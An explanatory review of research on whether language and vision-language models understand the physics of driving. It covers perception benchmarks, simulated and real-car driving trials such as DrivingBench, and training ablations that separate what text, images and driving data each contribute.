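Tests without physics can isolate errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues set easy questions, few of which involve physics, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, but failures of physical inference can't explain most of these errors. Extra reasoning helped little with pictures, so giving a driving model more time to think would probably do little to correct a misread distance.

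*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes visual tasks that are much harder for leading models, such as counting the separate regions or connected shapes in a picture. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of 85 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3, while three people averaged 96%. These model scores are far below the high scores on Kelly's questions, which shows how much a score for "vision" depends on the task. Keeping track of several cars and pedestrians may require similarly careful looking, though driving doesn't involve counting regions in a picture.

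*HumanSightBench* (2026) covers a wider range of visual tasks, from reading text to following moving objects. Its 2,876 questions are easy for people. Its designers excluded ambiguous questions and checked that the picture contained the evidence needed to answer, so a wrong answer is more likely to result from an error in visual perception than from a misreading of the question.

### Road scenes

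Wei and colleagues also made a version of their written driving test with pictures. Most of the pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator, which let them vary the weather, time of day and camera position. Some questions were about traffic signs and others about who had right of way at a junction.

GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the signs. It scored between 51% and 60% on junctions, where guessing would give 25%. It did slightly worse when it saw the junction from the front, which is the driver's view, than from above.

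On the written test, the same model scored 97% on right of way and choice of lane. It had apparently learned most of the rules but couldn't reliably work out from a picture where each car was. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and GPT-4o could consult handbook passages during the written test. Still, it is some of the best evidence that reading a road scene can be harder for a model than choosing the right action.

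Mini-InternVL, a model with only 2 billion parameters, scored close to chance on junctions before further training on pictures of this kind, and between 74% and 87% afterwards. GPT-4o's score on signs fell from 94% to 79% when the wrong options were signs of the same type as the right one, and it scored 85% on real photographs.

Wei's pictures don't move, so they can't test whether a model can judge speed or a closing gap. Recognising a junction from multiple-choice options also doesn't show that a model knows where each car is. In *Towards Physics-Informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that models can rely on language patterns instead of spatial skill when they answer questions in words. They instead use a grid that records where the objects in a scene are and how they relate to one another. They labelled 1,400 driving images this way, so researchers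 can compare a model's layout with the true one. Giving GPT and Gemini models a few worked examples with grids improved their spatial performance more consistently than giving them examples with only questions and answers.

A grid could expose a misplaced car before the model made any decision about it. Such errors also occur on real roads, where a general-purpose model controlling a car has misread boundaries marked by cones. But better vision won't help if the rest of the system doesn't use it, and some driving models largely ignore their camera images.

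For a closing gap, a test could separate seeing from inference by asking for the same answer in two ways. Suppose that the car ahead is 100 pixels wide in one frame and 110 pixels wide half a second later. If the closing speed is constant, the time to collision at the second frame is

first width × time between frames ÷ increase in width = 100 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5 s

This is tau calculated from two frames. If the model misreads the second width as 105 pixels, an error of less than 5%, its answer doubles to 10 s.

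Researchers could show the model the two frames and ask for both widths and the time to collision, then give it the correct widths as text and ask for the time again. If the model gets the time right only from the text, it has a problem with seeing, and a range-finder or a separate program that tracks other cars could supply the missing measurements. If it still gets the time wrong with the correct widths, better cameras won't help.

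## Trials with general-purpose models at the controls

Some driving experiments give the model the time to collision as text and ask only what to do. Because there is no picture to misread, any mistake must come from how the model uses the numbers.

### Five manoeuvres on a simulated highway

In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) put two small language models in charge of a car in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. At each step, the model read the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, centre and right lanes, then chose to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The prompt also included the rules that a time to collision below 2 s was dangerous, that the model could speed up only if the time to collision in its own lane was above 3 s, and that it should aim for about 30 m/s (108 km/h) when that was safe.

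For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to a reward. The reward rose with speed and fell after a collision. The network was not trained on language and practised driving for up to 50,000 steps, while the language models had no practice. Each system then made 100 runs on each of three roads. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the average speed, converted from the paper's speed scores.

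| Driver | Highway | Highway, faster-running version | Merging traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 steps | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s |

Gemma had the fewest collisions on all three roads, though on two of them its lead over reinforcement learning was small enough that it could have been chance. It drove at close to the lowest speed the simulator allowed and never changed lanes. Anvar and colleagues point out that this exploits a weakness of the simulator. The other cars pull ahead of a slow car, so it soon has few cars near it to hit. The study doesn't test a program that always chooses to slow down, which might have done as well.

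Both models also broke the prompt's rules. In one example, the time to collision was 1 s in the left and centre lanes and 4 s in the right lane. The rules favoured the safer lane, but both models kept the car in its lane and slowed down. In another, the car was travelling at 25 m/s with a time to collision of 6 s in its own lane, and neither model sped up. Both models had the correct numbers and rules, so neither misperception nor ignorance of physics can explain these choices.

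After only 20,000 steps of practice, the reinforcement-learning driver completed 63% of highway runs without a collision. Both language models completed a larger share without any practice. Knowledge from text may have replaced some of that practice, but the language models' low speed and the rules in the prompt could also explain the difference.

Qwen3-14B is a text-only model, so its results bear directly on what a model can learn from text. It is also the model in which Song, Bae and colleagues found activations that tracked energy. Gemma 3 was trained on images as well as text. Qwen did worse than Gemma on every road, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that images helped.

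The researchers also used the language models to help train the reinforcement-learning driver. During training, the language model scored each of the driver's actions from 0 to 10, and the score became part of the reward. Afterwards the driver drove alone, so the language model's slowness no longer mattered. When trained with Gemma's scores, it avoided collisions in 94% to 100% of highway runs, though at only 22 to 25 m/s. With Qwen's scores, the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined them with the rest of the reward, and one version avoided collisions in 57% of runs.

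### What the controllers do for the model

When the model chooses "faster", it doesn't decide how hard to accelerate. The choice only raises a target speed, as the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the simulator's documentation, explains. A low-level controller then sets the acceleration using a formula given in the Farama Foundation's *Control*:

acceleration = K × (target speed − current speed)

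where K is a fixed number. If K were 0.5 per second, a car 5 m/s below its target would accelerate at 2.5 m/s², then more gently as it got closer. For a lane change, another controller works out how fast the car should move sideways, which way it should point and how far to turn the front wheels. To do this, it runs the simulator's own equations of motion backwards.

Those equations, set out in the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, contain no mass and no friction coefficient. The car accelerates or brakes exactly as the controller commands, so it can't skid. The software has an option to simulate friction for programs that set the throttle and steering directly, but it is off by default, and the documentation lists no such option for the five manoeuvres.

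The model therefore needs very little physics. It only has to compare a few numbers with 2 and 3, because other software calculates the time to collision, the prompt contains the safety rule, and the controllers carry out the manoeuvre.

The rule depends on grip. Suppose the car is closing at 5 m/s on a slower vehicle that holds its speed. The limit given earlier for starting to brake, v/(2μg), where v is the closing speed, is 0.4 s on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and 2.5 s on ice with μ = 0.1. A warning at 2 s leaves plenty of time on the dry road but comes too late on the ice. A model that understood friction would allow more time in freezing weather, but that would bring no benefit in this simulator.

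Other highway studies divide the work in a similar way. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same five choices and describes them as tactical manoeuvres that avoid the need to model vehicle dynamics in detail. In *LA-RL* (2025), a language model reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses only whether to move one lane left, move one lane right or stay in the current lane.

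Using conventional controllers is a sensible way to build a car, since they are fast and predictable. But a low collision rate is then evidence that the model chooses manoeuvres well, and little evidence that it understands physics. The simulator also advances only when it receives an action, so the model has unlimited time to answer.

### Controlling a simulated car directly

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) describes a test in which models had less help from other software. Fifteen VLMs, 13 of them general-purpose, drove in the CARLA simulator through 100 scenarios that included pedestrians, merging traffic and sudden braking. They received directions, a front camera view and a view from above, and had to output the low-level controls themselves.

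The models did badly. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average score, 12.6, followed by Qwen2.5-VL 72B with 9.4, and the other 13 all scored below 6. The score is the product of separate marks for progress, safety and efficiency, so a car that earns half the possible mark on each gets only an eighth of the maximum. But the scoring formula can't be the only reason for the low averages, because Gemma 3 27B averaged 43.9 on one group of scenarios and 0.2 on another.

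Gemma 3 12B, which had avoided collisions in at least 75% of runs on every road in the highway study, scored 0.7. It now had to interpret pictures as well as control the car, and to drive on city streets instead of a highway, so the comparison can't show which change hurt its performance more.

Models that answered more questions about single images correctly also tended to drive better (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was weaker (0.42) for questions about what would happen next or the order of events. This would be consistent with vision being the main obstacle, but with only 15 models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

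### A Corolla in a car park

Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, had four general-purpose models drive a real car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla. They mounted a small computer with cameras on its windscreen and used a modified version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, to operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. The models ran in ordinary coding applications on a laptop and had three tools:

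- *observe* returned camera images, the measured speed and steering, and the time left on the current command.
- *set_motion* took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds.
- *stop_now* braked at once.

Openpilot still acted as the low-level controller. It turned the steering percentage into a force on the steering column and tried to hold the requested speed. But no other software planned a path, kept the car between the cones or detected obstacles.

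The 127 m course ran between cones, with one left turn, two right turns and a few gentle bends, and ended in a parking area marked by blue cones. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and stopped the car if it left the course or was about to hit something. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. After a failed attempt, the operator asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong before it tried again.

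The table shows how far along the course each attempt got. The last column gives the median time between a motion command and the model's previous tool call, most of which the model spent thinking.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
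| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course a person could drive in well under a minute. According to Ramabadran and colleagues' leaderboard, that attempt used 6.6 million tokens, which would cost $7.74 at list prices. Eight of the ten failed attempts ended at the first corner.

Progress counted only while the car was within 4 m of the course's centre line. This limit helped Astra's first attempt, in which the car swung up to 5.4 m wide before recovering. The attempt scored 49%, but would have scored 17% with a limit of 3 m.

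### Steering by an old picture

The car kept moving while a model generated its next command, but braked if the current command ran out first. A new command replaced the old one immediately. By the time a command from Astra took effect, the car had typically moved about 4 m since Astra's last camera image was taken. In its second attempt, Grok sent its last command 17 s after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 m in that time.

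These distances correspond to v·t, the reaction part of the stopping formula. At 1 m/s, a vehicle travels 4.9 m during a 4.9 s delay, while braking on a dry surface takes about 7 cm. DrivingBench therefore tests reaction distance much more than braking distance. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel 68 m during the same delay, nearly twice the 35 m that a human driver needs to react and stop on a dry road.

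Allowing for the delay takes only simple physics. The *observe* tool reported the car's speed and the age of the image, so a model could multiply speed by delay and treat the cones as that much closer. All four models could surely do this calculation in a written test. Astra described the problem clearly, but only after the car had drifted over the left line of cones on its first attempt. It wrote that several seconds of thinking had meant "several additional meters of travel".

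But delay doesn't explain the ranking. Sol was almost as quick as Astra but made the least progress, and Fable was the slowest but came second. Fable usually let its commands run out, so the car stood still while it generated the next one. In its second attempt, the car moved only 15% of the time, and one command relied on an image that was 55 s old. The car had hardly moved since that image was taken, so the delay wasted time but did little other harm.

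### Steering in percentages

The car was harder to steer after it had stopped to wait for a model's next command, because openpilot can turn the steering wheel only once the car is rolling. The wheel took a median of 1.9 s to complete 90% of a requested change when the car was already moving, and 4.0 s from a standstill. Of the 32 large steering changes the models requested, 26 came after the previous command had run out and the car had braked. The car then set off almost straight, even if the model had requested a sharp turn.

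A driver has to discover this kind of behaviour in a particular car, and the design of the controls affected how easily the models could do so. In earlier versions, Ramabadran and colleagues had the models describe a path, such as by listing points in metres, or specify its curvature, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. This worked badly because the models couldn't easily read such quantities from a camera image. They also judged absolute distance poorly, as Li and colleagues' video tests would suggest.

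The final version used percentages, where 100% meant turning the steering wheel by 180°. A percentage gives no more information about the road than a curvature does, but *observe* reported the measured steering on the same scale, so a model could compare its command with what the car had done. After its first attempt, Sol noted that the steering had reached only about 1% two seconds into one command.

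A model can learn from text what curvature is, but not how quickly this Corolla responds. The measured reading gave it that information, much as a trial press tells a driver how an unfamiliar brake pedal responds. However, Ramabadran and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison, and they changed other parts of the design at the same time. For instance, the earlier versions rejected turns that were too tight, while the final one accepted them and steered as far as it could. The advantage of percentages is therefore something they observed during development, not an experimental result.

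### A wrong figure in the prompt

Even with a request for 100%, the steering wheel typically reached only about 130°, which gave a turning radius of about 16 m. A 90° turn at that radius covers a quarter of a circle:

¼ × 2π × 16 m ≈ 25 m

At 1 m/s it takes about 25 s. The prompt gave the time as about 60 s, based on a single calibration run before the trial. That figure was the models' only written information about how the car turned, and it was more than double the correct time.

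After its second attempt, Fable wrote that the car had rotated "far more than I expected" during eight seconds at 100% steering. At 1 m/s, eight seconds of full steering would turn the car by about 29°, while the prompt's figure implies 12°. Fable decided to use 30% steering as its default.

In its third attempt, Fable got round the first corner with repeated commands for 100% left. It then asked for only 30% at the right turn near the middle of the course. That turns the steering wheel 54°, which by simple proportion gives a radius of about 39 m. At that radius, a 90° turn would take about 60 m of road, but the aisle Fable was turning into is only 27 m long. The safety driver braked with the car pointing at a planted island. Fable had learned that the car turned more sharply than the prompt said, but it didn't work out how much steering the next corner needed.

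### Learning a car within one conversation

Between attempts, the models could improve only through *in-context learning*, which means using information from the current conversation without further training. Astra's improvement is the clearest example. After its first attempt, Astra proposed moving in shorter steps at about 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends. In the second attempt, it requested only speeds in that range, down from 0.7 to 1.5 m/s, and looked at the road 33 times instead of 13. Driving more slowly reduced the distance the car covered while Astra was thinking.

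Fable's improvement had more to do with seeing than with controlling the car. In its first two attempts, it crossed the line of cones at the first corner. Its plan for the third was to keep that line on its left, and it did.

Grok and Sol also diagnosed their mistakes correctly but repeated them. After its second attempt, Grok wrote that it should send each new command while several seconds remained on the old one. In its third, it announced "short overlapping moves", but the car had stopped before every new command arrived. Grok hadn't allowed for its own slowness. The median gap between its commands in that attempt was 17.7 s, so they could have overlapped only if each had lasted longer than that. Sol said it would ignore the colours of the cones and follow the line they formed. It then sent two commands to go straight and got no further than before.

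Ramabadran and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap and note that other researchers have found it in language models that play games. When a driving model explains a mistake accurately, that is weak evidence that it won't repeat the mistake.

Each model had only one conversation, so luck could explain much of the pattern. The models had also seen part of the course before their later attempts, so some of Astra's improvement may have come from knowing the route rather than the car. Still, Astra finished after only 32 commands across its two attempts, while the reinforcement-learning driver in the highway study took 1,000 steps before it began to learn. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but Astra's quick progress is what one would expect if practice mainly calibrates what a model already knows.

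### Why the attempts failed

The causes of failure fall into four groups, though many attempts had more than one cause. The table gives an example of each.

| Cause | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | GPT-5.6 Sol, second | Assumed that green cones marked the left edge and red cones the right, and drove over the line |
| Planning | GPT-6 Astra, first | Straightened and sped up too early, leaving too little room for the right turn |
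| Delay | Grok 4.6, second | Steered using a 17-second-old image and crossed the line |
| Hardware | GPT-5.6 Sol, third | Asked for 1 m/s, but the car reached 2.8 m/s as it pulled away |

Perception was the most common problem. In all eight attempts that ended at the first corner, the model misread the line of cones, usually by misjudging which side of the line the lane was on. Grok's first attempt ended when it drove straight into a gate of cones. Grok then wrote that the car was wider than it looked in the camera image, although the prompt included a warning about this.

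These mistakes are weak evidence about how well the models understand physics, because someone who understood tyres and turning circles could still drive on the wrong side of a row of cones. Physics mattered more in the planning and delay failures, where the model had to predict where the car would be several seconds later and how much room it needed to turn. Only two failed attempts got past the first corner, so there is little evidence about these skills.

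The low-level controller partly caused the hardware failures. While the car was standing still, the controller kept requesting more acceleration because the car wasn't yet responding. Once the car moved, the built-up request carried it well past the chosen speed. A model could not have foreseen this on its first start, though it could have seen the pattern in later speed readings. In the highway simulator, the car always followed the controller's commands.

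### Low speeds and models trained on images

The course demanded very little grip. The measured speed never reached 3 m/s. A car going round a 16 m curve at that speed needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, where r is the radius of the curve:

3² ÷ 16 = 0.56 m/s²

Dividing this acceleration by g gives a required friction coefficient of about 0.06. Even ice with μ = 0.1 would have provided enough grip, and the ground was dry. A model that didn't know roads can be slippery would have been at no disadvantage, so DrivingBench can't show whether these models could handle a car near its grip limits.

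The models also ran in different applications or with different delays, so the results compare whole systems, not just models. Astra often refused to drive during development, but all four models drove in every recorded attempt.

All four models can interpret images, so we can't tell from Astra's success how much of its skill came from text. Ramabadran and colleagues think it likely that none of them had been trained specifically to drive, but the companies' training data may well include pictures and videos of traffic. Qwen3-14B, used in the highway study, learned from text alone, but it never had to steer.

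## Training experiments on what text, images and driving data each add

Controlled training experiments are the most direct way to find out where a model's driving skill came from. Most experiments so far are *ablations*, which remove one component or input to see what depended on it.

### How a language model becomes a driving model

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. A picture can enter the model in the same way if another network, called a *vision encoder*, converts it into similar lists. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that works this way. Its vision encoder turns the front camera's picture into 512 visual tokens, which go into the prompt alongside the car's speed, written as text, and directions for the route. A small language model, Qwen2 with half a billion parameters,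 processes the prompt.

SimLingo can answer in words, but it drives by producing two sets of points. One set gives the car's planned position every quarter of a second, and the other marks the planned path every metre. Low-level controllers compute a target speed from the first set and a steering angle from the second. For example, if two successive positions are 2.5 m apart, the target speed is 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 m/s.

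SimLingo learns to produce these points by copying 3.1 million moments of driving that Renz and colleagues recorded in the CARLA simulator. Training reduced the distance between its points and the recorded ones. A rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data did the recorded driving, and it used a formula to choose its speed from the gap to whatever was ahead. SimLingo could therefore learn sensible following distances without reading anything about physics.

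Many driving models then go through a second stage of training, based on rewards. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, have their model write eight plans for the same scene. Software scores the plans, and each plan gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (plan's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, a plan that earns 8 has an advantage of +2.

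Copying usually comes before training with rewards because a model that has never seen a good plan rarely produces one by chance. *PixelPilot* (2026) found that copying alone worked better than rewards alone.

When pretraining improves a model's driving, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned physics from text, for instance that braking distance grows with the square of speed. It may have become better at modelling sequences in general, by learning which parts of a long series help predict what comes next. Or it may have learned better visual features, which make cars and lane markings easier to detect. Only the first would mean that physics learned from text is useful for driving.

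### Text-trained weights in a maze

*DecisionLLM* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text pretraining helps on a task without images. The model had to push a ball through a simulated maze, given the ball's position and velocity. The researchers trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter network on the same 130,000 recorded stretches of movement. One copy started with the weights of Qwen2.5, a model pretrained on text, and the other with random weights. The pretrained copy earned higher rewards, and its training was more stable.

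Lv and colleagues attribute the pretrained copy's advantage to skill at modelling sequences, though some knowledge of physics could also have helped, since the ball has momentum. They gave both copies a string of meaningless characters and measured how much weight the first layer gave to each part of it. In the pretrained copy, most of the weight fell on the end of the string, while in the random copy it was spread widely. Focusing on recent input helps in the maze because the ball's next movement depends mainly on its current position and velocity, and a model could learn to do this from any kind of text.

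Models that handled the maze entirely in text did badly. One that received a written description and no further training scored about −8, on a scale where 0 is random movement. Another, trained on movements written out as text, scored 16. The main 3-billion-parameter version, which received the numbers through a separate encoder, scored 142. Qwen2.5 couldn't apply whatever it had read about motion to the maze through text alone. The text format may be part of the reason, although DriveMA plans well with speeds and paths written as ordinary text.

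The nearest equivalent in driving is an experiment in *AutoMoT* (2026), which replaced a pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same network starting from random weights. The planned paths became less accurate, especially further into the future. The swap removed text and image pretraining together, so any of the three explanations could account for the result.

A comparison in *SimLingo* comes closer to isolating the effect of text. Renz and colleagues built a smaller version, SimLingo-BASE, whose language part had 50 million parameters and started from random weights. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, SimLingo-BASE scored 85.9 and completed 66.8% of routes without an infraction. The full version, with its pretrained language model, scored 85.1 and did so on 67.3% of routes.

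Text pretraining therefore brought no measurable benefit on this test. However, the two versions also had different vision encoders and trained for different lengths of time, which could have hidden a benefit. Pretraining may also matter most when examples are scarce, and SimLingo had far more recorded driving to learn from than the maze models had recorded movement.

Training on language tasks made little difference either. Renz and colleagues trained versions of SimLingo with and without two such tasks, explaining driving decisions and answering questions about the scene, and the Bench2Drive scores stayed between 84.4 and 84.7. Similarly, *Less is More* (2025) found that adding written scene descriptions to a driving model's prompt barely changed its plans.

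One kind of language training did change how SimLingo behaved. Its training data paired the same scene with several instructions, such as "speed up" or "change lane", each with its own calculated path. SimLingo then followed such instructions 73% of the time, up from less than 30%. The paths came from a *kinematic bicycle model*, which describes how a vehicle moves when its wheels roll without sliding, so the examples showed SimLingo how to slow down only when the tyres grip.

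### Pretraining the vision encoder

Image pretraining had a much larger effect. Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo-BASE with three vision encoders and entered each version in CARLA's official leaderboard, which tests cars on secret routes.

| Vision encoder | Driving score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, pretrained to match pictures with captions | 6.87 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on labelled photographs | 2.71 |
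| Same network as CLIP, starting from random weights | 0.45 |

All three scores are low because the routes are long and each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The CLIP version's score also varied across three submissions (6.9, 5.5 and 5.3), but by too little to explain a fifteenfold drop.

The language part started from random weights in all three versions, so pretraining it on text can't explain the differences. CLIP did learn from text in captions, but a caption such as "a red car on a wet street" mainly helps a network tell cars from streets and doesn't give the car's stopping distance. CLIP's network was also larger than ResNet-34 and had trained on far more pictures, so the gap between the two doesn't show how much the captions helped.

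Better visual features are the most plausible explanation. This fits the car park trial, in which general-purpose models most often failed by misreading the line of cones. But general pretraining isn't enough by itself. In *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026), performance fell when the researchers skipped training the vision-language model on driving data, and also when they kept its weights fixed during the first stage of training.

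### Naming a manoeuvre before planning it

DriveMA writes a short label for what the car will do over the next five seconds, such as "decelerate, straight", and then writes the path. Software can derive most of these labels from recorded driving and can check whether a planned path matches its label.

Before teaching the model to plan paths, Zheng and colleagues train it on predicting the labels and on 240,000 questions and answers about driving scenes. They call this stage action-centric pretraining. The table shows how the 2-billion-parameter model's results changed with its training. The rater score is based on people's ratings of possible paths, and the last column shows how often the path matched the label.

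| Training | Rater score | Rater score, hardest scenes | Label and path agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying paths, no labels | 7.741 | 7.094 | n/a |
| Copying labels and paths | 7.804 | 6.832 | 90.6% |
| The same after action-centric pretraining | 7.893 | 7.189 | 91.3% |
| Then rewards for good paths | 8.009 | 7.146 | 88.5% |
| Then rewards for good paths and agreement | 8.052 | 7.029 | 98.8% |
| Then rewards for good paths, agreement and correct labels | 8.060 | 7.251 | 98.8% |

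Action-centric pretraining raised the rater score by 0.09 overall and by 0.36 on the hardest scenes. It combined text, images and recorded manoeuvres, and it updated both the vision encoder and the language model. The improvement could therefore come from knowledge in the written answers, better visual features or practice with the labels.

Agreement between the model's written reasoning and its planned path rose from 88.5% to 98.8% because Zheng and colleagues added a reward for it. Pretraining had raised agreement by less than one percentage point. Before the reward stage, the model would sometimes write that it was going to accelerate at a green light and then plan a path on which the car hardly moved, apparently because the car had been standing still. The reward helped correct this kind of mismatch but improved the overall rater score by only 0.04.

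Agreement is also a weak sign of physical knowledge, because the labels are broad. "Decelerate" covers anything from slowing at about 0.45 m/s² to an emergency stop at almost 7 m/s² on a dry road with μ = 0.7. A model could match its label every time and still brake far too late on ice. Agreement doesn't prove that the label determined the path either, since both could follow from the same view of the road.

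In another version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues compared labels with longer, free-form reasoning. The 2-billion-parameter model's planned position after five seconds was on average 4.02 m from the recorded one with no language, 3.93 m with free-form reasoning and 3.62 m with a label. A 9-billion-parameter model with no language also averaged 3.62 m. The label's larger benefit suggests that the improvement didn't come from recalling physics in words, since free-form reasoning leaves more room for that, but small models may also write poor explanations.

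### Learning actions with the pictures hidden

Researchers working on robot arms have trained models on language and actions without any pictures. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) first tested a conventionally trained vision-language-action model (VLA) and found that it had learned to follow pictures more than words. When told to move the arm in a given direction, the model did so 98% of the time with a matching picture and 63% of the time with no picture. With a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

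The researchers then cut existing robot recordings into about 33,000 short movements and gave each a plain description, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". They pretrained one model on the descriptions, the arm's own position readings and the movements, with the pictures masked. They trained another model on the same movements with the pictures included. Both models then received the same further training, with pictures, for the tasks in the table. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

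| Pretraining on robot movements | MetaWorld simulator | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 38.3 |
| With pictures | 79.8 | 48.3 |
| Pictures masked | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| A mixture of both | 87.5 | 83.3 |

The figures for the real arm come from 60 attempts per model, enough to make a 33-point difference unlikely to be luck.

The real-robot tasks suggest that masking the pictures helped by strengthening the connection between words and movements. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons the instruction specified. The scene looked the same whichever button was the target, so a model that ignored the words could only guess. Better visual features can't directly explain the advantage, because it came from training without pictures.

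This connection is a form of grounding, but the model learned it from recorded movements, not from text alone. All versions started from the same model pretrained on text and images, so the experiment doesn't measure what that text contributed.

The method might not transfer easily to cars. A robot arm usually moves as commanded, but a car's response to the brake depends on the road surface. If neither the pictures nor the car's readings showed the surface, the model would learn an average response.

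### Predicting the next picture

Training a model to predict the next camera image could teach it how things move without any written physics. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-World, a model built on this idea. It plans the next half-second, generates a picture of what the car's camera should then show, writes out its reasoning about that picture and plans a three-second path. The table shows the average distance between planned and recorded positions when the researchers removed various parts.

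| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.30 m |
| No pretraining on future pictures | 0.57 m |
| No generated picture | 0.68 m |
| No reward stage | 0.71 m |
| No written reasoning | 0.85 m |
| No copying stage | 0.85 m |

Removing any of these parts roughly doubled the error or increased it further. But all five reduced versions did worse than BEV-Planner, an earlier planner without a language model, which had an error of 0.55 m on the same test. Removing a part may therefore have disrupted a system designed to work as a whole, so the table may exaggerate how much useful information each part adds.

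The test was also open-loop and used nuScenes, a set of recordings in which cars often keep moving as they were. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports that its model relied too heavily on the car's own recent motion in these recordings. A small error on such a test is weak evidence that the model can handle an emergency stop.

*DriveWLA* (2026) includes a better-controlled comparison. Its complete model scored 90.8 on NAVSIM, a planning test that combines safety, progress and comfort. When the researchers removed information about the future but kept the network's size and visual pretraining the same, the score fell to 89.8, so predicting the future added about one point beyond what better visual features could explain. Removing the language part lowered the score to 89.1, but this also removed part of the network, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of knowledge from text.

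Training a model to predict images half a second ahead probably teaches it little about grip. Braking as hard as the tyres allow shortens the distance travelled in that half second by about 0.9 m on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and by 0.1 m on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The difference is small and appears only in recordings of hard braking.

### Collision questions without a camera

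Pokora and Zhao's *Grounded Physics Representations Enable Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, a study for the 2026 COMPSAC computing conference, compared systems without testing visual perception. Every system received the positions and velocities of colliding objects at a single moment, which the language models received as text. The systems answered multiple-choice questions from a test called CLEVRER about what caused an event, what would happen next, or what would have happened without one of the objects.

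Pokora and Zhao's own system had only 171 million parameters. One part learned to predict motion by training on about 44,000 simulated episodes of falling, sliding and colliding objects, and an adapter passed its output to a small language model. The system answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the ordinary language models, and 59.4% for GPT-4o. On questions about what would happen next, it scored 63.4%, compared with 23.7% for GPT-4o. It also beat all four commercial models the researchers tested on these prediction questions, whether or not those models had tools.

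Most of the system's lead probably comes from practice with CLEVRER questions, although the paper attributes it to grounding the system's language in simulated physics. Pokora and Zhao had trained the adapter on thousands of these questions, while the other models had no practice with the test. Without the physics signal in the language model's input, the system still scored 65.6%, higher than any of the ordinary language models. The signal added 3.6 percentage points overall and 7.7 on prediction questions.

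The researchers suggest that training had already put some of the physics into the language model's weights. The model may also have learned which answers tend to be correct in CLEVRER. To distinguish these possibilities, they could train the same small language model on the same questions without ever connecting it to the physics part.

Replacing the objects' positions and velocities with zeros instead lowered accuracy to 7.2%, far below the 25% reported for guessing. This shows that false physical input can mislead the system, but it doesn't measure how much correct input helps.

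### Taking the physics out of the text

None of these experiments isolates physical knowledge that a driving model gained from text. A better experiment would compare four small language models that are identical except for their training. The first would be trained from scratch on ordinary text. The second would be trained on the same amount of text, but without passages on physical topics such as motion, braking, friction and weather. The third would be trained on sequences with a complex structure but no physical meaning, such as an artificial language. The fourth would be left untrained, with random weights.

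All four would then receive the same vision encoder and the same driving training. The encoder should learn from images without captions, since captions could reintroduce physical knowledge. Repeating the experiment with a weaker encoder would show how much the results depended on visual features. The final test should be closed-loop, in a simulator where friction varies, with every model given the same clues about the road surface.

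If physics from text matters, the model trained on ordinary text should do best, particularly on slippery roads and at speeds missing from its driving data. It should also need less driving data. If the benefit comes from learning to model sequences, the first three models should drive about equally well, and better than the one with random weights. If visual features matter most, changing the encoder should affect the results more than changing the text.

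Removing physics cleanly from the training text would be difficult, because novels and news reports also describe skids and crashes. Researchers could check their filtering with written questions. If it worked, the model trained on filtered text should fail questions about stopping distances but do as well as the model trained on the full text in grammar and other subjects unrelated to physics.

An experiment could also change one fact in the text instead of removing a whole subject. For example, the text could consistently state that braking distance is proportional to speed, while the driving lessons never go above 50 km/h. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, a car needs 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and 56 m from 100 km/h. A model that used the false rule would predict 28 m from 100 km/h and start braking 28 m too late. There would be no particular reason for a model that didn't use the text to make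 that error.

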